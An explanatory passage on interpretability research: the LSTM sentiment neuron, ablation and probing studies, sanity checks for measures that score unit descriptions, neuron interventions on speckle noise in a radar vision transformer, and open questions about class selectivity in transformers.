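The best-known selective unit outside image recognition is probably the "sentiment neuron". Radford and colleagues reported in 2017 that a single neuron in an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, closely tracked whether a review was positive or negative, even though the network was trained only to predict text.

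Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested how much the sentiment neuron matters to a classifier that labels sentiment using the model's neurons as input. Removing the neuron made only a marginal difference to the classifier and may even have improved it. A classifier that used 100 random neurons also did better than one that used the sentiment neuron.

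The comparison with 100 neurons is less damaging than it sounds, because the sentiment neuron could be far better than any other neuron and still classify reviews less accurately than 100 random ones combined. Many weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose each random neuron separates positive from negative reviews with a *d′* of only 0.3 (the distance between the two averages, measured in standard deviations). With equally common classes and bell-shaped responses, one such neuron would classify about 56% of reviews correctly. If the neurons vary independently, 100 of them together have a *d′* of 0.3 × √100, or 3, and would classify about 93% correctly. A single neuron with a *d′* of 2.5 would classify about 89% correctly.

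The results show that information about sentiment is spread widely through the language model. Donnelly and Roegiest measured the performance of a separate sentiment classifier, so it is unclear whether the language model itself uses the sentiment neuron to predict text.

The description of the sentiment neuron may also need qualifying. Donnelly and Roegiest tested the model on texts designed to mislead it and found that its final state, which includes this neuron, was particularly sensitive to the end of the text. The neuron's value at the end of a long review may therefore reflect the last few sentences more than the whole review.

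Leavitt and Morcos call the effect of removing the sentiment neuron "equivocal" in one of their 2020 papers and "minimal" in the other. They find this hard to reconcile with work by Dalvi and colleagues (2019), in which removing units selective for linguistic features harmed language models more than removing less selective ones. Redundancy could explain part of the difference, since removing the sentiment neuron leaves in place all the other neurons that carry information about sentiment.

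More recent evidence on sentiment supports looking at directions as well as neurons. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* reports that, in a range of large language models, a single direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text. Intervening on this direction changed the models' behaviour, both on toy tasks and on a standard sentiment dataset. The paper also traces part of the mechanism to a small set of neurons and attention heads (the components that move information between words). The 2017 LSTM is a different kind of model, so these results don't show that a direction would have outperformed its sentiment neuron.

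### Testing whether a description fits

The methods for checking descriptions of units have improved since 2018. Oikarinen and colleagues define a good description as one that predicts which inputs activate a unit strongly and which don't. Their 2025 study applies two sanity checks to the measures researchers use to score descriptions. The missing labels test randomly removes half the labels for a concept, which makes the concept too narrow, and the extra labels test makes it too broad. A reliable measure should give a lower score in both cases.

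The measures that passed both tests were intersection over union (IoU), correlation, cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. One method that failed is perhaps the most common. In it, people see only the images that activate a unit most and judge whether the description fits them.

The difference between a unit's average activation with and without the concept also failed. This matters for the dispute over selective units because the class selectivity index has the same kind of difference in its numerator. To illustrate the problem, suppose 10 of 1,000 images belong to a class, and a unit has an activation of 10 on each of these and 1 on every other image.

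| Measure | All 10 images labelled | Only 5 of the 10 labelled |
|---|---:|---:|
| Difference in averages | 9.00 | 8.95 |
| Class selectivity index | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| IoU, counting responses above 5 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Removing half the labels hardly changes the index, because the five unlabelled images have little effect on an average over 995 images. A high index therefore doesn't show whether a unit responds to one breed of dog or several, if those breeds together make up a small part of the dataset.

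Oikarinen and colleagues present their checks as minimum requirements for a measure, and they consider only descriptions of what activates a unit. A description could pass every check even if the unit has no effect on the output.

Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a network's internal activity, can't establish which units the network itself relies on. A probe learns its own weights, and the network may use the same units differently, or not at all. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) examined probes, which identify highly selective units as the most important. They used ablation to check whether the network relies on those units, and in their subtitle they describe their work as "falsifying the causal relevance" of such methods.

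### Neurons that respond to noise but don't help to remove it

Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, tested whether the neurons that respond most to a problem are the right ones to change to fix it. They studied SARMAE, a vision transformer trained to fill in hidden parts of radar images. Radar images contain speckle, a grainy noise that multiplies the true brightness of each point by a random factor. Singh and Krishna generated their own scenes, so they knew what each looked like without noise.

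They found 38 neurons that responded more to speckle than to similar patterns, and 36 of these still did so when part of the image was hidden. They then tried to repair the model's output as follows:

1. Run the model on a clean scene and on a noisy version of the same scene.
2. Run the noisy version again, but give the chosen neurons the activations they had in the clean run.
3. Measure the correlation *r* between the model's reconstruction of the hidden pixels and the true pixels, and calculate the share of the lost correlation that the change recovers:

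$$\text{recovery}=\frac{r_{\text{restored}}-r_{\text{noisy}}}{r_{\text{clean}}-r_{\text{noisy}}}$$

If noise lowers the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5 and the repair raises it to 0.65, the recovery is 50%. (The researchers averaged the top and bottom of the fraction over many scenes before dividing.)

Restoring the 36 speckle-selective neurons made the reconstruction slightly worse, with a recovery of −2.5%. Restoring 64 other neurons in the model's first block gave a recovery of 44.1% on new scenes. Singh and Krishna had chosen these 64 by using gradients to estimate how much restoring each neuron would improve the reconstruction.

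Location could explain some of this difference. All 64 neurons were in the block where restoration worked best, whereas 33 of the 36 selective ones were in later blocks. Singh and Krishna therefore also compared equal numbers of neurons chosen each way in deeper layers. Recovery was 18.8% for those chosen by estimated effect and −3.1% for those chosen by selectivity.

In another test, they restored the 64 neurons while keeping the selective neurons at their noisy values. The model kept 96.5% of the improvement, so the repair hardly depended on the selective neurons returning to normal.

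The 64 useful neurons seem to carry information about the scene itself. Activations from the same scene improved the reconstruction, but activations from a different clean scene made it worse (−20.2%), even though the two changes were matched in size. The speckle-selective neurons mostly tracked the overall distribution of brightness values, which reveals little about what the hidden part of a scene contains.

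The speckle-selective neurons had a describable preference but were the wrong place to intervene. This doesn't show that they are useless, because holding a neuron at its noisy value keeps it from changing without removing its contribution. The benefit of the 64 neurons also depended on the task. On a land-cover classification test, only restoring the entire first block gave a clear improvement.

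### Do the findings extend to newer models?

Leavitt and Morcos caution that their results are limited to convolutional networks trained to classify images. The transformer studies closest to the question test something slightly different. Singh and Krishna studied selectivity for noise, and other researchers have removed neurons tuned to types of sound or to particular cultures. *Category-Selective Neurons in Deep Networks* (2025) compares purely visual models with models that also use language. It looks for neurons that respond more strongly to faces, bodies, scenes or written words, using 40 images of each, and controls for simpler properties such as edges and textures. Finding such neurons is evidence that people can describe what the neurons respond to, but showing what the neurons do requires an intervention.

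None of these studies repeats the central comparison of 2018, which in a vision transformer would mean scoring every neuron for class selectivity, removing the neurons one at a time and recording the accuracy on each class. They also don't suppress class selectivity during training. There therefore seems to be little direct evidence about class selectivity in transformers and large pretrained models, and results from convolutional networks are a weak basis for predicting what such tests would find.

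The selectivity index would also need adjusting. Many transformers use the GELU activation function, which resembles a ReLU but gives small negative outputs for some inputs. If a neuron's average response is 0.05 for its top class and −0.03 for the others, its index is 0.08/0.02, or 4, though the maximum should be 1. Researchers could subtract the neuron's minimum response, as Leavitt and Morcos did with leaky ReLUs, or use mutual information instead.

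Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a unit in a transformer. The closest counterparts to a convolutional network's units are the neurons inside the transformer's blocks, because an activation function is applied to each one. The blocks add their outputs to a shared list of numbers that runs through the whole model. No activation function acts on each of those numbers separately, so there is less reason to expect any single number to correspond to a feature or a class.
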